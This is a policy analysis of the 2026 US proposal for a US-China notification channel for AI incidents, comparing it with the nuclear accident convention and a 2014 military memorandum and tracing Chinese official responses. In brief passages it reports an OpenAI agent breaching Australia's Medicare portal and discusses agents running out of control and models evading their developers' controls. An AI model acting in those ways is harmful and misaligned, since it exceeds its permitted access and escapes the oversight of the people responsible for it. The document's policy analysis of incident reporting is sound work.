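Chris McGuire argued that China sees the American wish for AI talks as an opportunity to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, as reported in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. McGuire worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire still proposed a narrow dialogue on AI safety, combined with tighter export controls, so that the United States would keep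 a large lead, write the rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also supports tighter controls as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI safety, though it would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

McGuire's plan would be hard to pursue in the trade talks. The truce depends on each government holding back some of its export controls. If Washington tightened its chip controls while Bessent was asking for an extension and more rare earths, China could respond by restricting minerals, and the AI dialogue would be part of the same negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment feared the opposite mistake, a "chips for safety" deal. The exclusion that Greer reportedly announced partly guards against such a deal, but it does not cover other possible concessions, such as a lower tariff or a longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

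The link could also work in the other direction. A government angry about a new tariff might find it easy to retaliate by withholding or delaying notifications. The October 2025 episode gives some reason to think the negotiators would keep meeting in a trade crisis, but their meetings are too infrequent for incident notification. The last three rounds took place in March, May and September, and an attack or a malfunction could do its damage long before the next one. A notification mechanism would need officials who were available at any hour and had orders to keep talking during a trade dispute.

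Those officials would also need help from technical agencies such as CAISI, and none of the four named participants in New York came from one. Senior trade officials can agree that the two countries should warn each other, but they are poorly placed to decide which failures are serious enough to report, or what a warning should contain for engineers in the other country to act on it.

Lü also raised the difficulty of carrying out an agreement. The results so far were mostly about procedures and frameworks, and disputes over technology exports, supply chains and security remained. Pressure from the US midterm elections in November and China's insistence on its sovereignty and right to develop could both affect how the two governments implemented what they agreed.

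## What the United States proposed on AI incidents

Bessent described the proposal in a few sentences on the evening of 20 September, when he and Greer spoke to reporters in the bank's lobby. He explained why the United States wanted a notification mechanism but said very little about how one would work.

### Bessent's description

According to Sedensky's Associated Press report, the fullest account, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a new "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Only the words "notification mechanism" are certainly Bessent's. The rest is Sedensky's summary, and it is the closest thing to a public definition of the mechanism's scope.

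Stanciuc summarises the scope differently, as AI incidents "serious enough to qualify as national security events". Sedensky's version would include a near miss that could have affected national security, while Stanciuc's would require officials to decide first that an incident had reached that level, which would probably mean fewer reports. The difference may come only from paraphrasing, but a negotiator drafting the arrangement would have to choose one version.

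According to Stanciuc, Bessent presented the idea as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. A channel would be much easier to set up, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, while two governments can start exchanging warnings as soon as they have named the officials who will send and receive them. A later administration could drop the channel just as easily, and having a channel does not by itself oblige either government to use it.

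The other part of the American plan was a formal dialogue on AI. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) treats the two ideas almost as one, although they would serve different purposes. A dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings at which officials compare their views of the risks, while a notification mechanism has to work between those meetings, whenever something goes wrong. The dialogue could help the mechanism, for example by giving technical experts a place to agree on what counts as an incident.

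Bessent gave no agenda for the dialogue that evening. The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026) lists subjects expected at later sessions: the weaponization of AI, safety principles, the protection of critical infrastructure and the prevention of cyberattacks. Stanciuc cites an earlier report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which expected US officials to bring up two dangers: cyberattacks directed by AI, and people misusing agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks by itself, such as running software or using websites). Nikkei also reported that the Americans would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This request matters for notification because laboratories are usually the first to know when one of their models misbehaves.

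Two weeks later, Bessent told Axios that the New York talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors' use of AI for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). This is the best available evidence of what he had in mind on 20 September, although he did not say that the mechanism would cover all of these topics.

### From opacity to transparency

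Bessent explained that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and thought that AI, "just like any cross-border activity", called for a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the leading AI power and the second. He did not say which cross-border activities he meant. Governments already warn each other about epidemics and nuclear accidents, and, as a Treasury secretary would know well, bank supervisors share information about failing banks.

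This opacity is a practical problem for a government under attack. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in one country starts breaking into an electricity company's computers in the other. The company's engineers can see the intrusion and perhaps trace it to a foreign address, but they cannot tell whether an intelligence service ordered it, a criminal group stole the agent, or a company lost control of its own product. If the other government reports within hours that one of its companies has lost control of an agent, and explains how to recognise the agent's traffic, the victim can block that traffic and has a reason not to retaliate. Such a warning would prevent the confusion that Xiao Qian described in May.

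Bessent's other phrase, "common threats", suggests that the two countries could also use notifications to warn each other about third parties. If criminals stole a powerful model from a Chinese or American laboratory, both countries would be at risk. The country sending such a warning need not admit any fault in its own AI, but it may have to draw on secret intelligence. Reporting a malfunction, by contrast, is embarrassing and has to be done very quickly. One arrangement could cover both kinds of message, but they would probably come from different agencies and need different rules.

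Bessent spoke of transparency only about incidents. He did not offer to disclose what American laboratories were training or how capable their unreleased models were, and he did not ask China to disclose the same about its own laboratories. Greer reportedly also kept chip controls out of the discussion.

### Whose proposal it was

The United States proposed the notification mechanism, as Sedensky's report states in its first sentence. Fortune ran the same report under the headline *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), which attributes the proposal to both countries, but nothing in the article's text supports that. The News International also attributes the proposal to the American side, and Stanciuc reports that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

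The two governments agreed that day that they wanted to keep talking about AI, and headline writers could easily have confused this with agreement on the American proposal. George Chen's description of the mechanism as an "initial outcome" also confuses the two. Chinese scholars had suggested incident reporting in the spring, but not on their government's behalf. The News International expected Trump and Xi to consider the proposal at their meeting that week.

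### Seven questions for a notification arrangement

An official who has just learned of an AI failure at three in the morning needs to know whether to call the other country, whom to call and what to say. A working arrangement would have to settle at least these points:

- which events trigger a notification
- who reports them
- who receives the report
- how quickly it must arrive
- what information it must contain
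- what the receiver may do with it
- how the sender's secrets are protected

Bessent touched on the first three and left out the other four. He named a type of event, AI incidents that could affect national security, but did not define it. He named the two countries as sender and receiver, but no ministry, agency or office in either.

Two existing agreements show how governments have answered such questions. One is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both the United States and China are parties. The other is a 2014 memorandum in which the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to notify each other of major military activities. There is no sign that Bessent had either in mind. The table compares his remarks with both agreements.

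| Question | Bessent, 20–21 September | 1986 convention | 2014 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Stated in outline: AI incidents that could affect national security | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter to another state's safety | Major developments in security policy and strategy; military exercises |
| Who reports | Country stated, agency unstated | The state with jurisdiction over the facility or its operator | Each defence ministry |
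| To whom | Country stated, office unstated | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The other defence ministry |
| How fast | Unstated | "Forthwith", with further details "promptly" | Routine notices, with no emergency alert until 2015 |
| What information | Unstated | Eight listed items, as far as the sender knows them | Policy and strategy documents; access for observers |
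| What the receiver may do | Unstated | Use the information freely unless it came in confidence; ask for more | Send observers when invited |
| How secrets are protected | Unstated | The sender may give information in confidence | Each side chooses what to disclose |

### The nuclear accident convention

The convention was a response to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radiation from the explosion. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it came into force a month later.

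The convention applies to accidents at the facilities and activities listed in Article 1, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel. The accident must also have caused, or be likely to cause, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention gives no figure for that significance, so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement. But officials at least know which facilities and activities are covered. Bessent's description contained no equivalent list, which could have included models above a certain capability, or attacks on power grids and banks.

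Article 1 also covers accidents involving "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control, so a government must report a private company's accident as well as its own. An AI arrangement would need a similar rule because private companies build nearly all of the leading American models. It would also need a way for the government to learn of incidents, since a government that relies on voluntary disclosure may have nothing to report. According to Brown, Bessent said in October that the US government's reviews of AI models were voluntary.

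Under Article 2, the state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It first reports the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Under Article 5, it then provides fuller information, including the known or assumed cause, the characteristics of the release, monitoring results and planned protective measures. It sends only what it has at the time and updates it later. This two-stage design would suit AI incidents, since engineers may know within an hour that an agent is out of control but need weeks to find out why.

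Under Article 7, each state must name contact points that are available continuously. The consultation mechanism that Bessent and Vice Premier He lead has nothing comparable. Article 5 lets the receiving state use the information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence. Under Article 6, the sender should respond promptly to requests for more information, as far as is reasonably practicable.

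The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover, and all five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said they would voluntarily report weapons accidents. Bessent did not say whether the AI mechanism would cover military or intelligence systems, which are presumably the ones both governments would be least willing to discuss. A rule like Article 3 would make reporting on those systems optional, so the governments could exclude them from the duty to report without declaring them irrelevant.

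### The 2014 military memorandum

The 2014 memorandum is closer to Bessent's idea in form. It is bilateral, voluntary and not a treaty, and its full title describes it as a "mechanism". The two governments announced it during President Barack Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2014, together with a second memorandum on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

Its contents are much less demanding than its title suggests. The first annex covers major developments in security policy and strategy, such as a new defence white paper, and the second covers the observation of military exercises. In both cases the government sharing the information has planned the event and chosen what to show, whereas an AI incident is unplanned and usually unwelcome, and the government reporting it may not understand it yet.

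In September 2015 the two ministries added an annex on crises, under which they would notify each other over an existing defence telephone link. This is the part closest to what Bessent proposed, and its history is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The link worked, but China declined because it was angry about the balloon.

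The episode shows that a channel without a treaty, which Bessent prefers, could go unused when it is needed. A legal duty would not have guaranteed that anyone picked up the telephone in 2023, but refusing would have meant breaking an agreement. However, the two governments agreed on the memorandum, and then extended it within a year, partly because it required so little of them. An AI agreement may also be easier to reach if it requires little. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that the AI talks be a modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical practices and advised against an arms-control-style deal. A simple channel for warnings would go further than they proposed, but it would be similarly modest.

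### An example: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No account of the New York talks mentions the breach, which is included here only as an illustration.

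The American proposal would not clearly have covered the breach. The company was American and the victim Australian, and a mechanism between Washington and Beijing would give Australia no right to a warning. China might still have wanted to hear about the breach, since an agent that can get into one government's portal can probably get into others. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to tell China, because Bessent left open whether a notification is due only when an incident affects the other country or also when it reveals a danger to both.

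If the portal had been Chinese, it would still be unclear whether the breach would trigger notification. Under Stanciuc's wording, a breach with minor effects would probably not qualify as a national security event. Under Sedensky's, it might, because an American agent inside a Chinese government system could affect national security even if it did little damage. Chinese officials would probably also take the breach more seriously than American ones. The United States would have to decide whether to report an event whose importance depended largely on how China saw it.

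OpenAI would first have to report to some part of the US government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has the expertise, but the Treasury made the proposal, and the agencies responsible for cybersecurity could also argue that they should receive the report. The US office that received it would then need a Chinese counterpart. It could call MOFCOM, which handles the trade talks, but a trade ministry could not secure the portal. Calling the portal's operators would help them more, but it would bypass the officials who decide how China responds.

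The Australian case is most instructive about speed, because the government learned of the breach about three months after it happened. The Soviet silence after Chernobyl, which led to a treaty, lasted less than three days. A deadline would help only if the arrangement also specified when it starts to run. If it runs from the breach, a company may miss it before noticing anything. Counting from the company's discovery of the breach would give companies that monitor their agents poorly more time after the breach to report than those that monitor them well. Counting from when the government finds out would be easy for the government to comply with but would not shorten a delay like the one in Australia.

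A useful first message could be short. It would identify the portal, give the time of the intrusion, and state that an American company's agent was responsible, that it had not acted on government orders, and whether it was still active. A later message could explain how the agent got in, what data it reached and whether copies remained. China would want the second message quickly to close the gap. The United States might hesitate to send it, because an exact description of the method could help Chinese hackers attack similar systems elsewhere.

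China could then repair the portal quietly, publish the story, open a criminal investigation or ban the company's products. Nothing Bessent said would rule out any of these. If the first notification led to a public campaign against an American company, American officials would be slower to send the next one, and the company would have a strong reason not to tell them about another incident.

### Objections and replies

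Most criticism published before the meeting was about AI talks with China in general, not about notification. The Carnegie Endowment called the scepticism about official dialogue "appropriate" and noted that some of it came from former US officials. Their doubts rest largely on the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the delegations had come to discuss different things. A notification mechanism has its own difficulties, but it is less likely to have this problem because its subject is narrower and both sides can be asked to fill in the same form.

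One problem is that the threshold is vague. "National security" could cover almost any event or almost none, and each government would decide for itself. A government could leave a serious failure unreported, or send so many trivial reports that an important one goes unread. A short test like the one used in public health could help. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread across borders, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The criteria for AI could include, for instance, whether the system was still out of control and whether it had reached computers abroad. Officials would still disagree about cases, but they would be debating whether specific criteria had been met.

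Notices would be hard to verify because neither government is likely to let the other inspect its laboratories' records. The receiving government would often have to take a notice on trust. Worse, a government could attack the other's computers and then use a notice to pass the attack off as a malfunction.

The nuclear convention has no inspectors to enforce it either, and at least one accident seems to have gone unreported. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no government reported one. An AI incident that reaches another country may also leave traces, in the victim's computer logs, which the victim can compare with the notice. If the sender claims that an agent was acting at random but the logs show it going straight for military files,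 the claim will soon be discredited.

This reply does not work for incidents inside a laboratory. If someone steals a model's weights, or a model evades its developer's controls without reaching the outside world, the other country has no logs to check and may never find out. Warnings about such incidents could be among the most valuable, particularly when criminals have the stolen model, but they would depend on the sender wanting the other country to be prepared. The sender has reason to want this when both countries are potential victims, which is presumably why Bessent stressed common threats.

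A government may also be reluctant to report an incident because doing so tells a rival that a safeguard failed, and perhaps how. The report may reveal which companies are careless, which systems are vulnerable and how capable an unreleased model has become. American companies would also worry about lawsuits and lost customers. If China reported an incident involving one of its open-weight models, the United States could use the report to argue for restricting such models altogether.

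It would help to require less information at first. A first notice can warn of a danger without describing the underlying flaw, and the technical details can wait until engineers have repaired the affected systems. The sender could also give information in confidence, as the nuclear convention allows. A promise not to use notifications as grounds for sanctions would help further, but the convention contains no such promise and either government would find it difficult to make. Secrecy may also be less useful than officials suppose. The Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl delayed disclosure by two days and did considerable damage to its credibility. Brown reports that Bessent later gave an example from AI, saying that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, which left an American company holding evidence of a Chinese problem.

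McGuire objects that China sees AI talks as an opportunity to extract concessions. This objection applies to notification because, if the United States wants warnings more than China does, China can ask for something in return, first for agreeing to the mechanism and then for using it. The best protection is probably reciprocity. If each side owed the other the same kind of warning, an American official could reasonably refuse to make concessions for something that China was also receiving. This works only if China believes it needs the warnings, and as of 20 September it had not publicly indicated that it did.

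Other critics wanted much more than notification. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, urged Trump and Xi to reach an international agreement that would ban AI systems capable of recursively improving themselves and guard against the use of AI for biological or nuclear weapons, The News International reports. A notification mechanism prevents none of these things because it starts to work only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for a fast-moving attack or an engineered disease. But Trump had rejected even a slowdown a few days before the talks, and a ban would have required both governments to verify what the other's laboratories were doing. Under Bessent's proposal, laboratories could build what they liked, and each government would only tell the other when something went badly wrong.

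## How China's official accounts described the AI discussion

China's first account of the talks, published about two hours after Bessent described his proposal, did not mention it. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026), by a reporter at the JPMorgan building, reports that Bessent briefed the press at 7.52 p.m. on 20 September. Xinhua, the state news agency, released the Chinese account at 10.03 p.m. New York time (10.03 a.m. on 21 September in Beijing). The officials who approved the text had probably heard by then that the proposal was public.

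### Xinhua's Chinese readout

The readout is two sentences long. The first names the place and the three principal negotiators. In the second, Xinhua reports "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on economic and trade issues, such as carrying out the results of earlier rounds and promoting trade and investment. AI comes last, in the clause 并就人工智能有关问题举行对话 ("and held a dialogue on issues related to artificial intelligence").

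In Chinese, the three adjectives come directly before "exchanges" (交流), which concern economic and trade issues. The clause on AI has its own verb and a separate noun, "dialogue" (对话), with no adjective. Xinhua therefore reported only that an AI discussion took place, without describing it as candid or constructive.

This is weak evidence that the AI discussion went badly, because the adjectives are standard wording. Chinese accounts of the Paris and Seoul rounds used the same three, even though the Chinese side was protesting against American trade investigations during the Paris round. State media also did not always keep the distinction. Lan Xinzhen (2026) applies all three adjectives to trade and AI together in *Consensus & cooperation*, a commentary for the state magazine Beijing Review, but the paraphrase is loose and also changes the principle of "mutual respect" to "mutual support".

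China Daily attributes the same account to a statement MOFCOM released on Monday, 21 September, so that statement and Xinhua's readout are probably the same text.

### The English and French versions

Xinhua sent out a short English version at 10.27 a.m. and a full one, *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), at 11.15. Both end with the sentence "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues", which separates AI from trade more sharply than the Chinese text does. The plural "dialogues" is not evidence of several sessions, because Chinese nouns do not usually mark number and the translator chose the plural. Xinhua's French report, *La Chine et les Etats-Unis ont eu des échanges francs, approfondis* (2026), says only that the two sides "exchanged" on AI and does not use the word "dialogue".

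Beijing had announced in May that the two governments would launch an AI dialogue. Because Chinese has no articles, the readout could mean either that the officials held that dialogue or just that they talked about AI. MOFCOM clarified the meaning three days later.

None of the versions contains any reference to:

- notification, or any other way of exchanging warnings
- AI incidents
- safety or security, which are the same word in Chinese (安全)
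- an American proposal
- a further meeting on AI

The readout also does not mention extending the trade truce or the Board of Trade, on which Bessent and Greer had just announced progress. China was as reticent about the main trade subjects as it was about AI.

### Questions at the Foreign Ministry

Over the next few days, reporters in Beijing asked Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, for more details. On 21 September The New York Times asked what progress the negotiators had made. Guo referred to the readout and said he had "no further information to offer", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026).

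The next day, a Sky News reporter mentioned the notification mechanism and asked whether the leaders would announce specific measures on AI, and whether China thought the Americans were acting in good faith or wanted to curtail China's rise in AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, Guo referred to the readout again and left the specifics to the "competent authorities". When the reporter returned to AI governance later, Guo called for the open and inclusive development of AI "for all and for good", a general statement compatible with almost any policy on notification.

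By 24 September Bessent was saying that the two countries had agreed on a formal dialogue with a line for AI incidents. The New York Times asked whether China had agreed to this, and Guo gave much the same answer as before. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) used the question as its headline, translating the incident line as an "emergency hotline".

At the same press conference, Reuters asked whether China had agreed to extend the trade truce to 10 January 2027, as Bessent had announced, and Guo referred that question to the competent authorities too. On 28 September, MOFCOM confirmed both the extension and a communication channel for AI incidents, Xinhua reported. Guo's refusal to confirm a measure therefore did not indicate that China had rejected it.

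### MOFCOM's briefing of 24 September

The competent authority was evidently MOFCOM, which held its regular briefing that afternoon, before dawn in Washington on the day Trump was to receive Xi. The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, began with trade. In China National Radio's full quotation, he said the two sides had discussed reciprocal tariff cuts, the Boards of Trade and Investment and an extension of the truce, and had reached several points of consensus.

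According to the next sentence, Vice Premier He and Bessent, as the "lead persons" for China and the United States, held a first dialogue on AI under the consultation mechanism.

The briefing gave more detail than the readout on both trade and AI. On trade, the spokesperson now named the boards and the truce but did not disclose what the negotiators had agreed about them. On AI, the spokesperson added who had talked and in what setting, but did not list the risks they had discussed or report any result. The phrase "several points of consensus" appears in the sentence on trade, so the briefing cannot be cited as Chinese confirmation of an agreement on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), an English report from a state newspaper, also separates the two subjects and gives AI its own paragraph.

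### What was "first" about the dialogue

MOFCOM applied the word "first" only to AI dialogue between He and Bessent as lead negotiators, within the consultation mechanism. Chinese and American officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but this does not contradict MOFCOM's claim, because other officials ran that meeting and the mechanism did not exist until 2025.

Other outlets shortened the sentence, which made the limits less clear. Yicai, relaying a report by Securities Times, kept the consultation mechanism but dropped the phrase about lead persons. International Business Daily, a trade newspaper, left both out of its headline and reported there that the ministry had confirmed a first dialogue on AI between the two sides, though it gave the full wording in the article. Global Times' headline also put "first dialogue on AI" before any mention of the mechanism. Someone who read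 only the headlines could easily think the Geneva meeting had never happened.

The full sentence shows, as the readout had not, that China counted the New York meeting as a session of the AI dialogue, not just a conversation about starting one, and that it placed the dialogue in the trade channel. In May the Foreign Ministry had announced the dialogue without tying it to the trade talks, but by September the vice premier in charge of those talks was leading it for China. This may partly explain why Guo had so little to tell reporters. Another ministry now spoke for the negotiations, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson would have been unwise to comment before it did.

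### What Chinese media reported

Despite the official silence, Chinese readers could learn of the proposal, and that it was American, within hours of Bessent's remarks. Three minutes after Xinhua published the readout, Caixin, a Chinese business news organisation, reprinted the text under a headline that mentioned the AI dialogue, which Xinhua's headline had not. At 2.14 p.m. Beijing time, Caixin reported under a new headline that Bessent had described an American proposal for a notification mechanism, which the two sides would put to the summit.

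Caixin's second report names Liao Min, a vice finance minister, among the Chinese officials who left the building at nearly 8 p.m. Every member of the delegation the press identified therefore came from the economic side of government. The report also includes Greer's remark that export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the agenda of the AI consultations. This supports the broader version of the remark, in which the exclusion covered the whole AI discussion and not only the proposed mechanism.

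China Daily's 22 September article on the talks does not mention Bessent's proposal, but it ends with the US-China Business Council's request about AI incidents. The state newspaper thus presented cooperation on incidents as something American companies wanted, two days after the US government had proposed a version of it.

In his or her commentary, Lan treats AI as the new element of the round, praises the "sense of responsibility" both countries showed by including it, and describes their dialogue as a way to explore "sound competition" and build consensus on rules. The commentary does not mention notification. Beijing Review published it on 24 September, the day of MOFCOM's briefing, so Lan may also have been waiting for official wording.

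The Phoenix TV commentator Lü Ningsi told viewers on 21 September that the Americans had raised both the dialogue and the notification mechanism, while the Chinese side had been "relatively low-key" and had confirmed only that a dialogue took place. Lü saw this as normal for the two governments, because American officials like to publicise measurable results for their audience at home, while Chinese officials stress principles and avoid fixing details too early.

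### Comparison with earlier rounds

Lü's explanation can be checked against what China published after other rounds of the trade talks. If Chinese officials never discuss American proposals, their silence in September means very little, but if they usually do, the silence needs a more specific explanation.

| Round | Time until Trump and Xi met | First Chinese accounts | American proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
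| Stockholm, July 2025 | Three months | A 90-day extension of the tariff suspension | None named |
| Paris, March 2026 | Two months | Tariff levels, a possible extension, a new working mechanism, complaints about US investigations | US tariff plans mentioned, but no proposal attributed to the US |
| Seoul, May 2026 | One day | Trade concerns and "practical cooperation", without specifics | None named |
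| New York, September 2026 | Four days | Earlier agreements, trade and investment, a dialogue on AI | None named |

The Seoul readout is the closest match to the New York text, with nearly the same phrases and even less detail. China Central Television published it on 13 May, the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. It does not mention the Board of Trade or tariff cuts, which became the main trade results of the summit. MOFCOM (2026) gave details of the results on 16 May, and an official from its department for the Americas later explained them at greater length. In September, the ministry again waited until the summit was over before publishing a detailed account.

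In Paris, by contrast, Li Chenggang, the trade negotiator who called the New York talks "not bad", spoke to reporters at some length. According to Xinhua, Li listed the subjects under discussion and said that the Americans had explained their latest tariff changes and what they were considering next, and that the two sides had discussed a possible working mechanism to promote trade and investment. He also made public China's objection to two new American investigations.

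That last item is the best available precedent for the notification proposal. It was probably an early form of the Board of Trade, which Greer first raised that month. Li was fairly open in disclosing it while it was still only an idea, but presented it as something both sides had discussed and did not credit Greer. China later accepted the board.

MOFCOM gave less detail at its regular briefing three days after the Paris talks. CGTN's *China to leverage Sino-US economic consultation mechanism to enhance communication* (2026) reports that the spokesperson listed broad subjects such as tariff arrangements and bilateral trade, much as He Yadong did in September. By contrast, two days after the Stockholm talks ended on 29 July 2025, MOFCOM disclosed a specific result, the extension of the tariff suspension.

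China can therefore publish specifics within days of the talks, as it did after two of these four rounds. Those two readouts came months before the leaders next met, while the two vague ones came within four days of a summit. Four rounds are a small sample, and Kuala Lumpur fits this pattern less well because the negotiators there had an initial consensus only days before the leaders met.

### Explanations for the silence

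Outright rejection is unlikely, because Guo was willing to criticise American policy that week but expressed no doubts about the AI proposal. At the press conference where Sky News asked about notification, on 22 September, the day before a state visit, an Agence France-Presse reporter raised Bessent's threat to punish countries that serviced Iranian airliners. Guo replied that China opposed "illicit unilateral sanctions".

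China may have been undecided, at least at first. Caixin reported on 21 September that the proposal would go to the summit, which implies that the negotiators had not settled it on the Sunday. This explanation is weaker for MOFCOM's briefing on the 24th. The ministry's later account, published by Xinhua, dates the agreement on a communication channel to the eighth round, which ended on 23 September. If that date is right, He Yadong did not mention the agreement at the briefing even though the negotiators had already reached it.

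The most convincing explanation is that Chinese officials did not want to announce a result before Xi had met Trump. This fits the Seoul precedent, and it would also explain why MOFCOM named the truce as a subject on 24 September but did not confirm its extension until after the summit. If the officials had welcomed the mechanism on 21 September and the leaders had then failed to agree on it, the public failure would have reflected badly on Xi. Bessent risked less by speaking early, because even if China declined the proposal, the administration could still show voters that it had tried.

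The silence is also partly due to habit. Chinese officials have used the same readout template for several rounds, and it does not include the other side's proposals. The clause on AI was an addition to that template. The Seoul readout did not mention AI, even though Bessent announced the next day that the two countries would start talking about it.

Some Chinese officials may also have disliked the American framing. A notification mechanism designed in Washington could look like one of the frameworks that Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong did not want China "folded passively" into. Guo's preferred wording, AI "for all and for good", is also consistent with China's preference for the United Nations as the main channel, which the Foreign Ministry restated on 28 September.

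However, there is little evidence that this caused the silence. When MOFCOM did confirm an arrangement, it used the term 沟通渠道 ("communication channel") instead of 通报机制 ("notification mechanism"), Caixin's translation of Bessent's phrase. The new term is softer, since a channel can carry questions and denials as well as reports and does not imply a duty to notify anyone. But the White House also used it, so the two sides probably agreed on the wording. China may have pressed for it, or the Americans may have offered it to make agreement easier.

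## The summit and the months after it

Trump and Xi took up the American proposal four days after the New York talks. Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House released its summary of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11.29 p.m. on the 25th.

### The agreement on AI

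The main passage on AI in the American account is three sentences long, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to this passage, the two countries had already set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which they had not yet set up.

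The White House uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, although the term usually means AI far more capable than people. A channel for only that kind of AI might cover no system now in use. Trump had said that all US documents would use the new name because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use it, but China kept writing "AI" in its own account.

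Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. The leaders adopted the softer term "communication channel" and dropped the reference to national security. The wording now covers even minor failures, but officials have less guidance on when to use the channel because the only threshold the Americans had mentioned is gone. The agreement sets no deadline for a warning and names no office in either country.

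The purpose of the dialogue had also changed slightly. In New York, Bessent talked about common goals and common threats, while the leaders' text refers to "risks and benefits". China may have asked for the mention of benefits, since Guo had called that week for AI "for all and for good". But the Trump administration also promotes AI and is unlikely to have objected.

Trump had not wanted much more than this. Before the summit he wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel did not require new guardrails, which he was reluctant to add because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Reuters report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*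 (2026).

Trump was only partly right about China's position. Beijing had not endorsed a slowdown, but Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". His statement is compatible with the channel, but it suggests that he wanted to go beyond the status quo on AI.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs overall, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, valued its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. He thought this could keep the relationship stable for longer than personal diplomacy between two leaders could.

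The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A failure in a military AI system could plausibly fall under either arrangement, and neither government has said which one its officials would use.

### China's account of the summit

China confirmed the channel in a list of eight results, which was online in Chinese by 4.08 p.m. Beijing time on 26 September, less than five hours after the White House released its fact sheet. Guo had refused all week to discuss the subject.

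AI is the seventh item in the English version of China's list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). It comes between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two sides agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's wording is the same, except that it uses "SI" instead of "AI".

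The Chinese and US accounts still differ slightly. China expected the next exchange "in" November, while the White House's "by" also allowed an earlier date. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), calls it the next "dialogue" (对话), the word MOFCOM had used for the New York meeting. This suggests that China expected a second session of the same kind, not just a few remarks about AI at another leaders' meeting.

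Foreign Minister Wang Yi said less about incidents when he briefed reporters on the visit. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That covers criminals who use a model for an attack, but does not clearly cover a model that malfunctions. Wang also said the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other", which was probably a criticism of American technology controls.

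Chinese state media received the AI agreement warmly. In *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a state radio report, Diao Daming of Renmin University described the two countries as a pair of engines for global AI governance. In *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026), Da Wei, the director of Tsinghua CISS, told China Central Television that the new arrangement was especially important. He called it a 通报机制, or notification mechanism, although the broadcaster's own text used the official term, "communication channel". Da does not speak for the government, but his wording suggests that at least one well-placed Chinese expert understood the channel much as Bessent had first described it.

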